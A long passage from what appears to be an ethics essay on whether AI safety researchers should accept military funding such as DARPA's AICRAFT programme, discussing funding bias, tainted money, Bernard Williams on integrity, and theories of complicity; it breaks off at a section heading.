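AI research doesn't yet seem to have anything comparable to the Cochrane review. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of AI papers with industry funding grew from less than 2% in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of industry-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Industry-funded papers also increasingly cited one another. The higher citation rates don't show that the findings are biased, since companies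 could be funding better researchers or supplying more computing power.

Other work shows that the conditions for bias exist. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) argues that academics who study language technology increasingly depend on companies for data and computing power, which makes universities vulnerable. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises a political article about AI in which five of the seventeen authors, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had ties to for-profit companies. The article didn't disclose these ties, so readers may not have known to allow for them.

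The medical results don't automatically apply to DARPA, because a bias depends on what result the funder wants. A drug company wants its drug to work, and an AI company that pays for a safety test of its own model would like the model to pass. DARPA isn't selling a model, and an army that will depend on a system has good reason to want to know its faults before a war. A programme manager may still want successes to show to superiors, and AE Studio wants pilots good enough to recommend for an extension. So if medicine is a guide, AE Studio's stake in AICRAFT's results deserves at least as much attention as DARPA's. A researcher who turned down AICRAFT for fear of biased results and then tested models for the company that made them might have moved to a funder with a stronger interest in a particular result.

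### What researchers say in public

Thurston thought that military funding weakens opposition to military projects among the people best able to criticise them. He cited Donald Hicks, recently an undersecretary of defence, who had said he would like to cut off funding to scientists who took Pentagon money and then spoke out against Pentagon projects. Karp noted that other defence officials quickly repudiated the remark. But a scientist who heard both statements might still have kept quiet to avoid risking her next grant.

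This can happen without threats. Helena Wisniewski, who directed DARPA's mathematics programme, urged the people it funded to go out and support it. Thurston thought this was natural, since people with NSF grants defend the NSF too, but awkward for grant holders who doubted the programme. He also quoted the head of SDI's university research office, who said that a grant to someone at MIT was "really something to sell" to Congress. A respected scientist's grant can therefore help promote a military programme even if the scientist never praises it.

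Williams's account of his own DARPA grant, which Browder and colleagues include, shows how a recipient's views can soften. When he first heard that DARPA did not use peer review, he was too stunned to ask a question. He later came to think it healthy to have several ways of choosing research, because peer review is rather conservative. His argument is reasonable, though he described it as perhaps a rationalisation. He also voiced these doubts to an audience of mathematicians, so the grant had not silenced him.

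Gururaja is another counterexample. He helped write the critical analysis of the Pentagon's funding calls and acknowledged in it that military money partly supported his work. But a few outspoken recipients don't show that the rest feel free to speak, since people who keep quiet usually leave no record of it. CSET found that AI professionals whose employers had held Pentagon contracts tended to view such work more favourably. The contracts may have changed their minds, or people who already approved of military work may have been more likely to take those jobs.

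The danger probably grows as researchers depend more on the funder. A researcher who earns $1,000 from AICRAFT loses little by criticising DARPA afterwards. AE Studio, which hopes for much larger government spending on alignment, has more reason to be tactful. This matters for catastrophic risk because people inside a programme are often the first to learn that a client is misusing a method. Publicly refusing the money can also influence others, but Karp warned that scientists who pressure colleagues to refuse military work also restrict academic freedom.

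### Los Alamos at the University of Michigan

People at the University of Michigan are now having a similar argument about a $1.25 billion computing facility the university plans to build with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs and maintains American nuclear weapons. Rohde, who teaches at the university, published her criticism of the plan in August 2026. Los Alamos researchers would get 85% of the floor space and the university's researchers 15%. The laboratory uses such computers, among other things, to study whether ageing warheads remain safe and reliable. That is partly safety research, but similar calculations can also help design new warheads.

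The university replies that the facility will do research and won't manufacture weapons. In a 10 July letter to Congresswoman Debbie Dingell, which Rohde quotes, leaders of the university and the laboratory wrote that the facility may help improve brain cancer surgery, discover drugs and predict extreme weather. They accused critics of spreading "sensational claims" about its nuclear ties. University officials have also said that their faculty's research will be distinct from the laboratory's weapons studies.

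The university and Los Alamos both acknowledge the weapons research. Ceccio, speaking for the university, told Michigan Advance that the facility's primary purpose would be to continue the laboratory's classified work, including research on nuclear weapons. ExchangeMonitor's *Proposed UMich data center would support Los Alamos nuclear weapons research* (2026) reports that Patrick Fitch, a deputy director at Los Alamos, said much the same at an open house and also mentioned research on plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads.

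Los Alamos is the main client here but not the main funder. It would contribute $300 million, while the university is responsible for securing $850 million. The university's scientists would therefore not depend on the laboratory's money the way computer scientists in 1985 depended on the Pentagon's, but they could still depend on its staff and machines. The university has already hired Los Alamos scientists as joint faculty, and Fitch has described a "loop" in which national security work contributes to basic science and the university's science contributes to nuclear weapons research. Rohde expects this to shift scientific computing towards the laboratory's problems. Her prediction is plausible for people who work with Los Alamos, but less so for a cancer researcher who only wants time on a faster computer.

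She has a more direct precedent for the effect on publication. From 1946 to 1972, the university ran the Willow Run Laboratories, a largely classified centre for military research whose sensors the armed forces used in Vietnam. The same sensors could have detected oil spills and crop disease, but the military sponsors refused when the laboratories' experts tried to share them with environmental scientists at the university. If the new facility's classified work had civilian uses, its sponsors could block them in the same way.

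In 1968, the university adopted rules against research whose specific purpose was to kill or incapacitate people, and restricted contracts that gave outsiders a veto over publication. The contracts at Willow Run didn't meet these standards, and the university cut its ties in 1972. While the university ran Willow Run, officials with security clearances could at least review the contracts and results. Officials now admit that the university probably won't know what Los Alamos does in its part of the new facility, so it couldn't check whether that work met the same standards.

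## Tainted money and personal integrity

If the University of Michigan could prove that Los Alamos would have no influence on what the university's scientists study, publish or say, some critics would still want the university to stay away. In its strongest form, the purity objection is that taking the money is wrong even if the research is sound, anyone may read it, the client won't misuse it, and another researcher would take the money and do the same work if the first turned it down.

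The people who call objections to military money "purity" are mostly critics of those objections. Saunders-Hastings (2021) observes in *Send Back the Bloodstained Money* that attacks on "dirty money" in general tend to draw charges of puritanism or hypocrisy. The "purity" label covers two claims. One is that the money carries a *taint*, a moral stain that passes from its source to whoever takes it or whatever it pays for. The other is that taking the money would violate the recipient's *integrity*. In the philosopher Bernard Williams's sense, people have integrity if they act in keeping with the commitments that make up their lives.

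Either claim can hold without the other. Suppose an army asks a pacifist to repair its targeting software as an unpaid volunteer. She receives no tainted money, but the work would violate her convictions. If she later wins a poetry prize and learns that the money came from a family of arms dealers, the money may be tainted, but she did not betray her convictions by writing poems. Taint would also affect everyone who took the same money, whereas integrity depends on each person's convictions, so a retired officer who believes in the armed forces would betray no conviction by joining AICRAFT.

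### How money could carry a stain

In Sophocles' play, Oedipus kills his father without knowing who he is, and years later a plague strikes the city where Oedipus lives. The ancient Greeks thought that a killing could pollute the killer and the people around him even if he was not to blame. Philosophy Talk's *Tainted by the Sins of Our Fathers?* applies this idea to someone who works in a factory whose bombs kill thousands. The worker isn't guilty of the killings but may feel somewhat responsible for them, a condition called taint. Another common name for it is moral pollution, which Appiah (1991) uses in *Racism and Moral Pollution*. His essay is part of an anthology on collective responsibility that discusses events such as the My Lai massacre and apartheid, in which far more people were connected to the wrong than committed it.

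Making bombs explains the factory worker's feeling of responsibility, however the factory pays her, so her case doesn't show that money itself can be tainted. Taint is a separate objection only if it can come from the money alone, apart from the work the recipient does.

The best candidate for tainted money is money made by doing wrong. In the 1840s the Free Church of Scotland accepted donations from American slaveholders. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, toured Britain in 1846 demanding that the church "send back the money", and said that by taking it the church had "made itself responsible for slavery". The people whose forced labour had produced the money had a strong claim to it, but returning it to the slaveholders would not have satisfied that claim. If the problem had been that the money itself was tainted, or that it was owed to the enslaved, the church could have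 dealt with it better by spending the money on abolition.

Saunders-Hastings makes better sense of the demand. She reads Douglass as arguing mainly that gifts distort political relationships and judgement. A church that has thanked slaveholders for their generosity will find it harder to condemn them. Writing for HistPhil (2021), she calls this a political theory of dirty money and not merely an ethical one. Because the theory concerns the effects of gifts, it applies to military grants whether or not the money itself is tainted. In 1985, for example, the head of the US Office of Naval Research asked mathematicians for their assistance "in return", and wanted them to help Congress understand what his office did.

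Modern disputes over donors are often about effects too. After MIT took money from the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, the law professor Lawrence Lessig argued that institutions may accept money from criminals if the donor stays anonymous, so that the gift doesn't help his reputation. According to Quartz's *Is it ever OK to take donations from people like Jeffrey Epstein*, Rob Reich, who studies philanthropy, replied that nobody can guarantee anonymity, because a donor can always tell his friends. Both were discussing whether the gift would launder the donor's reputation. If the money itself were tainted, keeping the donor anonymous would not change that.

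Prospect's *Should charities accept money from ethically dubious donors?* (2019) recalls that General Booth, the founder of the Salvation Army, was prepared to take money from almost anyone. If taint passed from hand to hand, his charity would have passed it on to the hungry people it fed, and nobody believes that. A defender of taint therefore has to explain why it stops somewhere. The natural explanation is that the people who were fed did nothing to support the donor's wrongs, but then taint depends on the recipient's conduct rather than the money's history.

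DARPA's money is harder to call tainted than the slaveholders' donations. It comes from taxpayers and lenders, so its origin is no worse than that of any other public money. Any taint would have to come from what the Pentagon does with the rest of its budget.

### Two identical papers

Suppose two teams independently build the test for hidden objectives and publish the same paper word for word, with the same data and terms of use. DARPA paid one team and a foundation paid the other. A company that wants to check its models can use either paper and will catch the same models.

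Suppose the journal accidentally swapped the two funding acknowledgements. Someone who believes that taint lowers a paper's value would condemn the wrong paper until the correction came out. They would then have to change their mind about both, even though neither paper's claims about AI models had changed.

A defender of taint could reply that an object's history often affects what it is worth to us. Many people would refuse to wear a murderer's jumper, even after a thorough wash, and a widow would not swap her wedding ring for an exact copy. But we value the ring as that particular ring, whereas we value a research finding for what it lets people know and do. Anyone who repeats the experiment can have the same finding without touching the original paper.

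The DARPA team may still have done wrong by taking the money. The test shows only that any such wrong did not make the paper worse.

### The same tax money through another agency

William Browder advised his fellow mathematicians to take defence grants and pointed out that the Pentagon was spending "our tax money". Suppose Congress can send $1 million for a study of hidden objectives to either DARPA or the National Science Foundation. Either way, the same researcher receives it under the same contract, and the same people use the results.

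If the taint comes from the government that fights the wars, NSF money is tainted too. If it comes from DARPA, Congress can remove it by moving the money to another part of the budget. Neither answer is attractive. The first implies refusing all federal money, which would at least be consistent, but very few of the scientists who refuse military grants do so. Richard Karp told the 1986 Berkeley panel that the Pentagon accounted for 72% of the federal research and development budget, though a smaller share of basic research. Scientists who refused defence money were already giving up a lot of potential funding, and under the first answer they would have to give up all other federal funding as well.

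There is good evidence that agencies aren't interchangeable. Senator Mike Mansfield's 1969 amendment limited research sponsored by the Defense Department to projects that "directly and apparently" relate to defence, and left long-term basic research to civilian agencies. Under such a rule, a defence grant suggests that an official thought the project would help the military. This is a reason to care about who the client is and what it wants, but it isn't an objection to the thought experiment, which keeps both the same.

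Karp's own example shows how little it can matter which budget the money comes from. He said that when Congress wouldn't pay for Lewis and Clark's expedition across the American West, President Jefferson promised that the army would contribute $15 to $20 for every civilian dollar. People who think the expedition was wrong because it prepared the way for conquest would presumably think the same if civilian money had covered all of it.

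### The Dachau hypothermia data

At Dachau, the wrong was in the research itself. Between August 1942 and May 1943, Sigmund Rascher and other doctors at the concentration camp put prisoners in tanks of ice water and then tried various ways to rewarm them. The German air force wanted to know how to save airmen who came down in cold seas. Robert Berger, a surgeon who reviewed the experiments in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1990, put the number of victims at 280 to 300, of whom 80 to 90 died.

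Dozens of medical papers cited the results after the war. John Hayward, a Canadian hypothermia researcher, used them in work on survival suits. He disliked using them but saw no other source, because no ethical experiment could cool people that far. Others thought using the data insulted the victims, who had never agreed to take part, or made the experiments look like real science. Neither side defended what Rascher did, but they disagreed about whether a later researcher could use the results to save someone from drowning.

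Whether the results were reliable is a separate question. Berger examined the records and concluded that they weren't, because the records were incomplete and inconsistent and there were signs that Rascher had falsified data. Rascher's cruelty might have made a reader suspicious, much as a drug company's sponsorship does, but it could not have shown which measurements were false. If the measurements had been accurate, the murders would not have changed that. Someone could also have believed that the data were accurate and would save lives, but that researchers should still not use them without the survivors' permission.

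If torture and murder can't make an accurate measurement false, a defence grant can't either. The case against using the Dachau data also depends on the fact that doctors killed people to get it, whereas AICRAFT's engineers run experiments on software. A reader who refuses to use the Dachau data therefore has no similar reason to avoid an AICRAFT report, even if they think the researcher should have turned the project down.

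### George the chemist

Williams told the best-known story about turning down such work in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, his 1973 book with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job, partly because poor health rules out some of them. His wife has to work to support the family, and they have nobody reliable to look after their small children. The resulting strain is harming them all, especially the children.

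An older chemist offers to get George a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research into chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept because he opposes such warfare. The older man isn't keen on it either, but he points out that neither the job nor the laboratory will disappear if George refuses. The job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and will probably pursue the research more zealously than George would. The older man admits that he is trying to get George the job partly because this rival alarms him. George's wife, whom he loves deeply, sees nothing particularly wrong with the research.

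Utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that aims at the greatest total happiness, implies that George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thought utilitarians would find this answer obvious, while many other people would doubt it was right. He traced the difference to *negative responsibility*, the idea that people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. If George refuses and the rival makes faster progress, a utilitarian holds George responsible for the difference and gives no separate weight to the fact that the rival did the research.

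Williams objected that this leaves out what a commitment is. Some wants are tastes, which people can give up when doing so produces more satisfaction overall. A commitment, whether to a person, a cause or a career, is what someone's life is about, at least for a time. Williams meant George's opposition to chemical and biological weapons to be a commitment of this kind. Under utilitarianism, George would have to treat it as one source of satisfaction among many, and drop it because another chemist happens to be zealous. What he does with his life would then depend on his rival's plans. Williams called this "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

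Williams concluded that the utilitarian answer is wrong in George's case, but his companion story shows that he didn't think integrity always wins. Jim, a botanist, wanders into a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty people. The captain offers to let the other nineteen go if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably, though not obviously, right that Jim should do it, and that Jim couldn't simply call the matter none of his business. He gave no rule for telling the two cases apart, but he suggested that it may matter that the people in danger are standing in front of Jim, and noted that George's decision makes a smaller difference.

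Williams's story gives no reason to think that the laboratory's findings are false or that its wages would taint the food George's family buys with them. Williams also didn't say that the older chemist was wrong to make the offer, or that a chemist without George's convictions would have the same reason to refuse it.

The researcher considering AICRAFT is in a milder position than George. She doesn't need four hours' pay to look after her children, and the project aims to make AI systems safer, whereas George would do the most good by being less effective than his rival. Both differences make it easier for her to refuse without hurting anyone close to her, but they also make the work easier to accept. Much depends on whether she has a commitment like George's, as someone who has spent ten years campaigning against military AI does. A vague dislike of the Pentagon is a taste, and Williams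 agreed that the utilitarian can reasonably ask people to set tastes aside.

Integrity can also be a reason to accept the money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes much of Williams's work as an attempt to stop moral theory from alienating people from their deepest values. If a researcher has organised her life around preventing an AI catastrophe and believes DARPA will pay for her best idea, colleagues who press her to refuse are asking her to put that project aside.

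### What consequentialists can reply

A consequentialist could simply count George's misery, since thirty years of wretchedness in the job might change the result. Williams rejected this reply. If George would feel bad only because he thinks he did wrong, and the utilitarian has already worked out that he did right, the utilitarian should regard the feeling as irrational and give it little or no weight. Giving such feelings full weight also has ugly results. If most people in a society are so prejudiced that the mere presence of a harmless minority makes them miserable, the total could favour removing the minority, provided it is small enough and the prejudice strong enough. Williams suggested that utilitarians should ignore such feelings altogether, which would mean ignoring George's too.

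Consequentialists can separate the right act from the character they want people to have, so they can be glad that George is the sort of person who refuses and still call his refusal a mistake. Williams answered that this distinction doesn't help George decide. George wants to know which act is right, and according to consequentialism it is whichever has the best consequences. I think the consequentialist reply is stronger as a judgement of George's character than as advice to him.

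The strongest objection to Williams's story comes from the people the weapons might kill. Suppose the rival's zeal gets a weapon finished two years early, and a government uses it in those two years to kill 500 people. Their families could fairly ask why George's life project mattered more than those of the victims. In the original story, the rival is only "likely" to push the research along faster, and nobody knows whether this will lead to any deaths. Integrity is a much better reason to decline when the effect of declining is small or very uncertain than when declining will lead to a known number of deaths.

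Consequentialists can also point out that people build their lives around terrible causes. A loyal secret policeman may feel alienated from his deepest commitments if he has to stop beating prisoners. Williams's account explains why stopping would be hard for him, but it should not give him a reason to continue. This objection worries me less when integrity is a reason to turn down a job, because declining rarely deprives others of anything they had a right to.

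### Moral self-indulgence

The sharper commenter on LessWrong accused people who refuse military work of optimising for the feeling of clean hands. Williams had already discussed this charge in Jim's case, where the complaint is that refusing would be self-indulgent squeamishness. He admitted that the charge is powerful, but denied that it adds any consideration Jim has overlooked. To accept it, Jim would have to regard his reluctance as just an unpleasant experience, like nausea. If he thinks his reluctance shows that the act is wrong, he has no reason to regard it that way until somebody shows that the act is not wrong. If he already regards it that way, he doesn't need the charge to tell him that an unpleasant feeling matters less than people's lives.

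Williams's later essay *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* considers the charge that refusing to take part in wrongdoing is self-indulgent. The charge is easiest to make against someone who says that others will no doubt do evil, but at least it won't come about through him. Williams answered that a refusal is self-indulgent only if the person's main concern is his own goodness. A person may give to the poor because they are hungry or because he wants to be generous, and the same refusal can likewise come from concern for others or for his own goodness.

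A researcher might refuse to work for DARPA because she wants to feel clean or because she thinks the work is wrong. One way to tell these motives apart is to imagine a pill that removes all guilt about working there. If she only wants to feel clean, she can take the pill and sign up. But the pill doesn't answer the objection that the work is wrong, and it may even do harm, since it would stop her from noticing that wrong.

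The commenter offered no evidence about anyone's motives. Rorvig is also an odd target for the charge, because he is a journalist and had no offer of research work from AE Studio to turn down. His comment is mostly about wars, misuse and the forum's purpose, with very little about himself.

### Whether "purity" is the right word

At the start of the 1986 panel, Karp listed the reasons for scientists' growing hostility to the Pentagon. According to the transcript published by Browder and colleagues, a minority felt that all Pentagon money was tainted. Even this minority had a causal view, that the military-industrial complex had an interest in prolonging the arms race. The other reasons were that certain programmes such as SDI were dangerous, that the defence budget was too large, and that military money distorted science, threatened academic freedom and gave a few officials too much power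 over a field. All of these concern what the money does, and investigation could show that some are false.

Critics of a tobacco or oil fortune mix their reasons in the same way. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Billionaire Philanthropy* (2021) calls Charles Koch's money dirty because of how he made it, but also says the money pays for disinformation and improves his family's reputation. The complaint about disinformation would be just as serious if he had made the fortune honestly.

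Much of Rorvig's criticism is also about effects. He suggested that the only point of military alignment is to make AI as dangerous as possible while staying just within the limits of safety. This implies that a military with safer systems will take bigger risks. He also compared AICRAFT to someone who visits a 3-D printing forum and offers to pay people to print weapons. The comparison would work equally well if a charity were paying, because the alarming part is the weapons. Calling his criticism a concern about purity makes it easy to overlook whether he is right about what the armed forces will do.

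Rorvig's complaint about Iran and Venezuela doesn't depend on effects, but it is a worry about complicity, meaning a share in wrongs that others commit, rather than about tainted money. His anti-war convictions, and his remark that he was speaking only for himself, sound more like a concern for integrity. But he also asked that AI safety forums not welcome such calls, and his own commitments can't support a request to people who don't share them. His prediction about misuse could support that request, if it is correct.

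### Whose reason it is

Institutions can have commitments too. *Billionaire Philanthropy* argues that universities exist to serve the public and that philosophy departments in particular should be sources of moral and civic virtue, so taking Koch's money conflicts with their purpose. If the University of Michigan professed a rule like the ones it adopted in 1968 but broke it, its members could complain of betrayal even if the research did no harm. That complaint doesn't apply to LessWrong, which has not adopted a rule against military recruitment.

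An individual can decline work on grounds of integrity without first estimating its risk, and her reason for declining doesn't change what that estimate should be. If the pacifist withdraws from a project to test for hidden objectives and an equally able colleague takes over, the test is just as likely to work and just as useful to the people who adopt it. The head of her laboratory can therefore excuse her without cancelling the project, and can give the work to the retired officer without thinking less of either of them.

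The choice is harder if nobody else can do the work. Her reason for refusing is the same as before, but the test will not exist, and if it would have prevented an accident, the accident will happen. She can still refuse, as George did, but her integrity doesn't cancel that loss.

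## Complicity, and how much risk reduction could outweigh it

A researcher who declines military work to preserve her integrity has a reason that may apply only to her. Complicity would be a reason for other people to decline too. If an army is doing wrong and her work helps it, the victims can complain about her part in it, whatever her own commitments are.

### What complicity requires

Complicity requires contributing to the wrong, not just having contact with the wrongdoer. A dentist who is paid with a bank robber's stolen money hasn't helped with the robbery, but someone who lends the robber a gun has, even if he charges nothing. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, similarly argues that an accomplice must have contributed something, and distinguishes responsibility for the outcome from taint.

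The most detailed account of complicity comes from Chiara Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin. Their book *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) treats complicity as a contribution to a wrong that somebody else commits. According to their précis *On complicity and compromise* (2017), people who rob a bank together are more than complicit, because each commits the robbery and is fully responsible for it. Someone who pardons the robbers years later may be less than complicit, because the pardon comes too late to contribute. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, lists other dubious relationships, such as keeping company with wrongdoers or quietly assenting to what they do, which become complicity only if they encourage the wrong.

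Critics of military research don't always make this distinction. In *The Social Responsibility of Game AI*, Cook (2021) surveyed five years of papers at two conferences on AI and games and found 28 with military funding or co-authors, 15 of them from the last year. Cook called the military's presence there inappropriate at best and "at worst, complicity with killing and oppression". Giving a talk in the same building as a military researcher doesn't contribute to killing. But Cook pointed out that people at these conferences spend their time criticising and improving military papers, and that the military uses such events to recruit and to look respectable. A reviewer who corrects an error in a paper on battlefield planning does contribute, though very little.

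### Taking part without making a difference

Other philosophers think that someone can be complicit in a wrong by joining in, even if they contribute nothing to it. As *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* explains, Kutz starts from two common assumptions: people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it, and only if they could have controlled whether it happened. But when a large group does something terrible, it may be true that no individual member made a difference or had control, in which case these assumptions imply that nobody is accountable.

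Kutz (2000), in *Complicity*, bases accountability on what he calls a participatory intention, which is an intention to do one's part in something a group does together. Suppose five people volunteer to shoot a prisoner they know is innocent. All five fire, but one unknowingly has a blank cartridge. She did nothing to cause the prisoner's death, but few people would excuse her. Kutz's explanation is that she shares accountability for what the group did because she did her part in a plan to kill him.

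Critics reply that no theory of groups is needed, because the shooter had every reason to think she was killing someone when she pulled the trigger, and knowingly taking that risk is bad enough. This explanation works less well for a case in Bazargan-Forward's *Complicity* (2017). A villain asks other criminals for money to hire an assassin and receives hundreds of small donations, far more than he needs. The murder would have happened without any one donor's money, and each donor may have known this when she gave it. Bazargan-Forward still thinks that each donor is liable for the murder. He doubts that a slight rise in its probability could explain why, and thinks Kutz is on the right track.

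Another of his cases shows that joining in isn't necessary for complicity either. A woman with a grudge against a bank sees a robbery in progress and a police car approaching. She pretends to need help, the police stop for her, and the robbers get away without knowing she exists. She wasn't part of any group or shared plan, but English and American law would treat her as an accomplice. So contributing can be enough on its own to make someone complicit and, if Kutz is right, so can joining in.

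Compare two researchers. One, the toolmaker, uses a defence grant to write software that makes image classifiers harder to fool, and publishes it for anyone to use. The other, the tuner, adjusts an army's targeting system so that it finds more of the targets on the army's list. A commander later orders the destruction of a village, and the army uses both the software and the targeting system to carry out the order.

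On Kutz's account, the tuner is complicit even if the army would have destroyed the village without his adjustments, because he meant to help it find targets. The toolmaker meant only to make classifiers more robust, a goal she shared with her funder, and she had no part in any plan to attack anyone. The case against her is stronger if she promised in her application to strengthen the armed forces, as calls for basic research often encourage applicants to do.

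Both verdicts depend on how someone describes the group's goal. The tuner could say that his goal was accuracy, which the army might have used to spare villages. This is less convincing because targeting systems have few uses besides attacking targets. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, would widen Kutz's principle so that knowing participation is enough for complicity. That would weaken the tuner's excuse, but it would also make many more people complicit.

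### Lepora and Goodin's formula

For Lepora and Goodin, complicity comes in degrees. How much someone is to blame depends on how bad the wrong was, how responsible she was for contributing, how much she contributed, and how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the relationship as a formula:

blameworthiness = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

- *BF*, the badness factor, is how bad the main wrong is.
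- *RF*, the responsibility factor, depends on whether she acted voluntarily and whether she knew, or should have known, that she was contributing and that the act was wrong.
- *CF*, the contribution factor, depends on how central her contribution was, how close it was to the wrong, and whether she could have reversed it, among other things.
- *SP* is the extent to which she shared the wrongdoer's purpose.

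If RF is zero, the total is zero, so a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit but not to blame. The total can still be positive when SP is zero, because someone can knowingly help with a wrong she doesn't want to happen.

BF measures how bad the act is, not how much the person who committed it is to blame. Lepora and Goodin imagine a man who shoots a woman because somebody has threatened to kill his wife. His act is worse than the threat, but the person who made the threat is more to blame. Likewise, the soldiers who destroy the village may bear little blame if they act under duress, but that doesn't reduce the blame of anyone who freely helped them.

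Taken literally, the formula has two problems. It gives a positive result for someone who shares the wrongdoer's purpose but contributes nothing, although Lepora and Goodin think such a person isn't complicit. So it must apply only to people who have at least potentially contributed. It also doesn't multiply SP by BF, so sharing a shoplifter's purpose would add as much as sharing a mass murderer's, unless the SP score already reflects how bad the purpose is.

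The scores below for the two researchers are invented. BF and SP range from 0 to 10, and RF and CF from 0 to 1.

| | Toolmaker | Tuner |
|---|---|---|
| BF | 10 | 10 |
| RF | 0.5 | 1 |
| CF | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| SP | 0 | 1 |
| Blameworthiness | 0.1 | 4 |

The toolmaker could foresee that an army might use her software, but not that it would destroy a village. Her software was also only distantly connected to the attack. The tuner knew what his system was for, and he wanted the army to win the war, though he would never have chosen that target. On these scores, he is 40 times as much to blame as she is.

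The formula has no term for the funder. The defence grant matters only because it gave the toolmaker a reason to think about military uses. If a charity had paid for the same software, her contribution would have been the same, and she might have been slightly less responsible for it.

Replaceability affects the contribution factor (CF). According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a contribution is essential if the wrong could not have happened without it in any similar situation, and potentially essential if that is true in only some of them. A back-up assassin is potentially essential because the first one might miss. If another engineer would have tuned the targeting system, the work of the engineer who did tune it wasn't essential, so his CF should be lower, but not zero.

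The score for the tuner also assumes that he worked at some distance from the attack. In the same summary, someone who develops a better face-recognition algorithm counts as a contributor to later harm, but consultants who install a tracking system for an oppressive regime count as joint wrongdoers. If the tuner sat with the commander and adjusted the system for that operation, he would be more than complicit, and the formula would not apply to him.

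### Implicated researchers

Some critics of military AI avoid the language of blame. In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) call AI researchers "implicated subjects", Michael Rothberg's term for people who contribute to or benefit from a system of domination that they didn't start and don't control. They say the term describes a person's position and doesn't imply guilt.

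They base this on the field's long dependence on military money. The US Defense Department has funded AI research since the 1960s, and the big technology companies that publish much of today's research also work with armies and weapons manufacturers. Researchers get grants, high salaries and status from this arrangement. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia cite figures showing that the potential value of the department's AI-related spending rose from $269 million in 2022 to $4.3 billion in 2023, 95% of the federal total.

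Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia advise researchers to refuse military funding when they can and seek other sources, such as civilian government grants, philanthropic foundations and crowdfunding. They advise those who can't avoid it to examine how their research serves military aims and look for ways to collectively sabotage those aims. Sabotage could be dangerous in safety research, because a sabotaged test for hidden objectives may let a dangerous system through. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia don't expect the same of everyone. A professor with a permanent job can turn down a grant more easily than a foreign student whose place depends on one.

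### Whether almost everyone is complicit

Like Widder and colleagues' criticism of basic research, such distant connections seem to implicate everyone who publishes useful software. They also seem to implicate taxpayers. Suppose an American pays $10,000 in federal tax and an eighth of it goes to defence. She gives the armed forces $1,250 a year, more than the $1,000 an AICRAFT researcher receives. The researcher takes money out of the defence budget and could help the army only through her work. Kutz's opening examples include citizens of a country that recklessly bombs another country's factories, and shareholders in a company that does business under a repressive government. *Complicity at a distance* quotes Hannah Arendt's warning about this kind of reasoning: "Where all are guilty, nobody is".

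Lepora and Goodin can answer that almost everyone may be complicit to some degree, but few people to a high degree. The taxpayer would go to prison if she refused to pay, so her responsibility is close to zero. Someone who publishes a general-purpose library acts freely, but her contribution to any particular attack is usually tiny, and she rarely has reason to expect the attack. The tuner also acts freely, but her contribution is not tiny and she has reason to expect an attack.

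Guilt also doesn't have to shrink as more people share it. In a case from *Being implicated*, Adam pours paint solvent into a lake, knowing that the solvent contains a toxin. Many others do the same because a normally reliable source told them it was harmless, and together they kill all the fish. Adam's small amount would have been harmless by itself and made no difference. It seems fair to be indignant at his recklessness, but not to hold the death of the fish against him. If all the others had known about the toxin too, it would be fair to hold the death of the fish against each of them, including Adam. By this reasoning, a researcher who makes no difference to a weapon may be more to blame for its victims if her colleagues also knew what they were building.

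Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia accept that most people are implicated in some injustice. If so, being implicated can't by itself be a reason to turn down a defence grant while continuing to pay taxes and publish openly. They also argue that military grants bring universities and armies closer, make the relationship seem normal, and help knowledge and staff move between them. These are predictions, and they are more plausible for a ten-year research centre than for the toolmaker's single grant. If she declined the grant and published the same software with a charity's money, the army could still download it.

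### When enough good outweighs complicity

A review of Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* recounts the question that prompted the book. After a medical talk in a war-torn country, a young soldier asked Lepora whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes. Her answer could protect his victims from disease and pregnancy, but she wondered whether it had made her complicit in the rapes. A safety researcher who works for an army fighting an unjust war has a similar problem if her work only makes the war less harmful.

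Mellema thinks that contributing to another person's wrong is always blameworthy. Lepora and Goodin agree that it is always wrong in itself, but think it may still be the right thing to do if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. They call the blame in their formula *pro tanto*, meaning it counts against the act but may be outweighed. *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce* (Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues, 2024) applies this to fertility doctors whose clinics push unproven treatments. Such a doctor owes a response, which might be to challenge the clinic, reduce her part in what it does, or at least explain openly why she stays. Whether she is to blame overall depends on that response. A researcher who joins a military project would owe a similar response, even if she was right to join.

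This leaves open how much good is enough. Deontologists, who believe in moral constraints, disagree about whether any amount of good could justify breaking one. Absolutists think not. According to *threshold deontology*, a constraint holds unless breaking it would do enough good. A surgeon who must not kill one patient to save five may perhaps kill one to save a million. The threshold should presumably be lower for lesser wrongs, so it would take much less good to justify the toolmaker's contribution than the tuner's.

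Critics of threshold deontology object that any particular threshold seems arbitrary and has strange effects. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, a rescuer who could save 999 people by breaking the constraint must let them die. If one more person wanders into danger, she may break it and save all 1,000, so the 999 survive only because someone else was in danger too. Defenders can reply that the threshold is vague, like the boundary between a hill and a mountain, but that there are still clear cases on both sides. A vague threshold makes the theory more plausible but less useful to someone who isn't sure which side she is on.

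### Eight hundred expected lives

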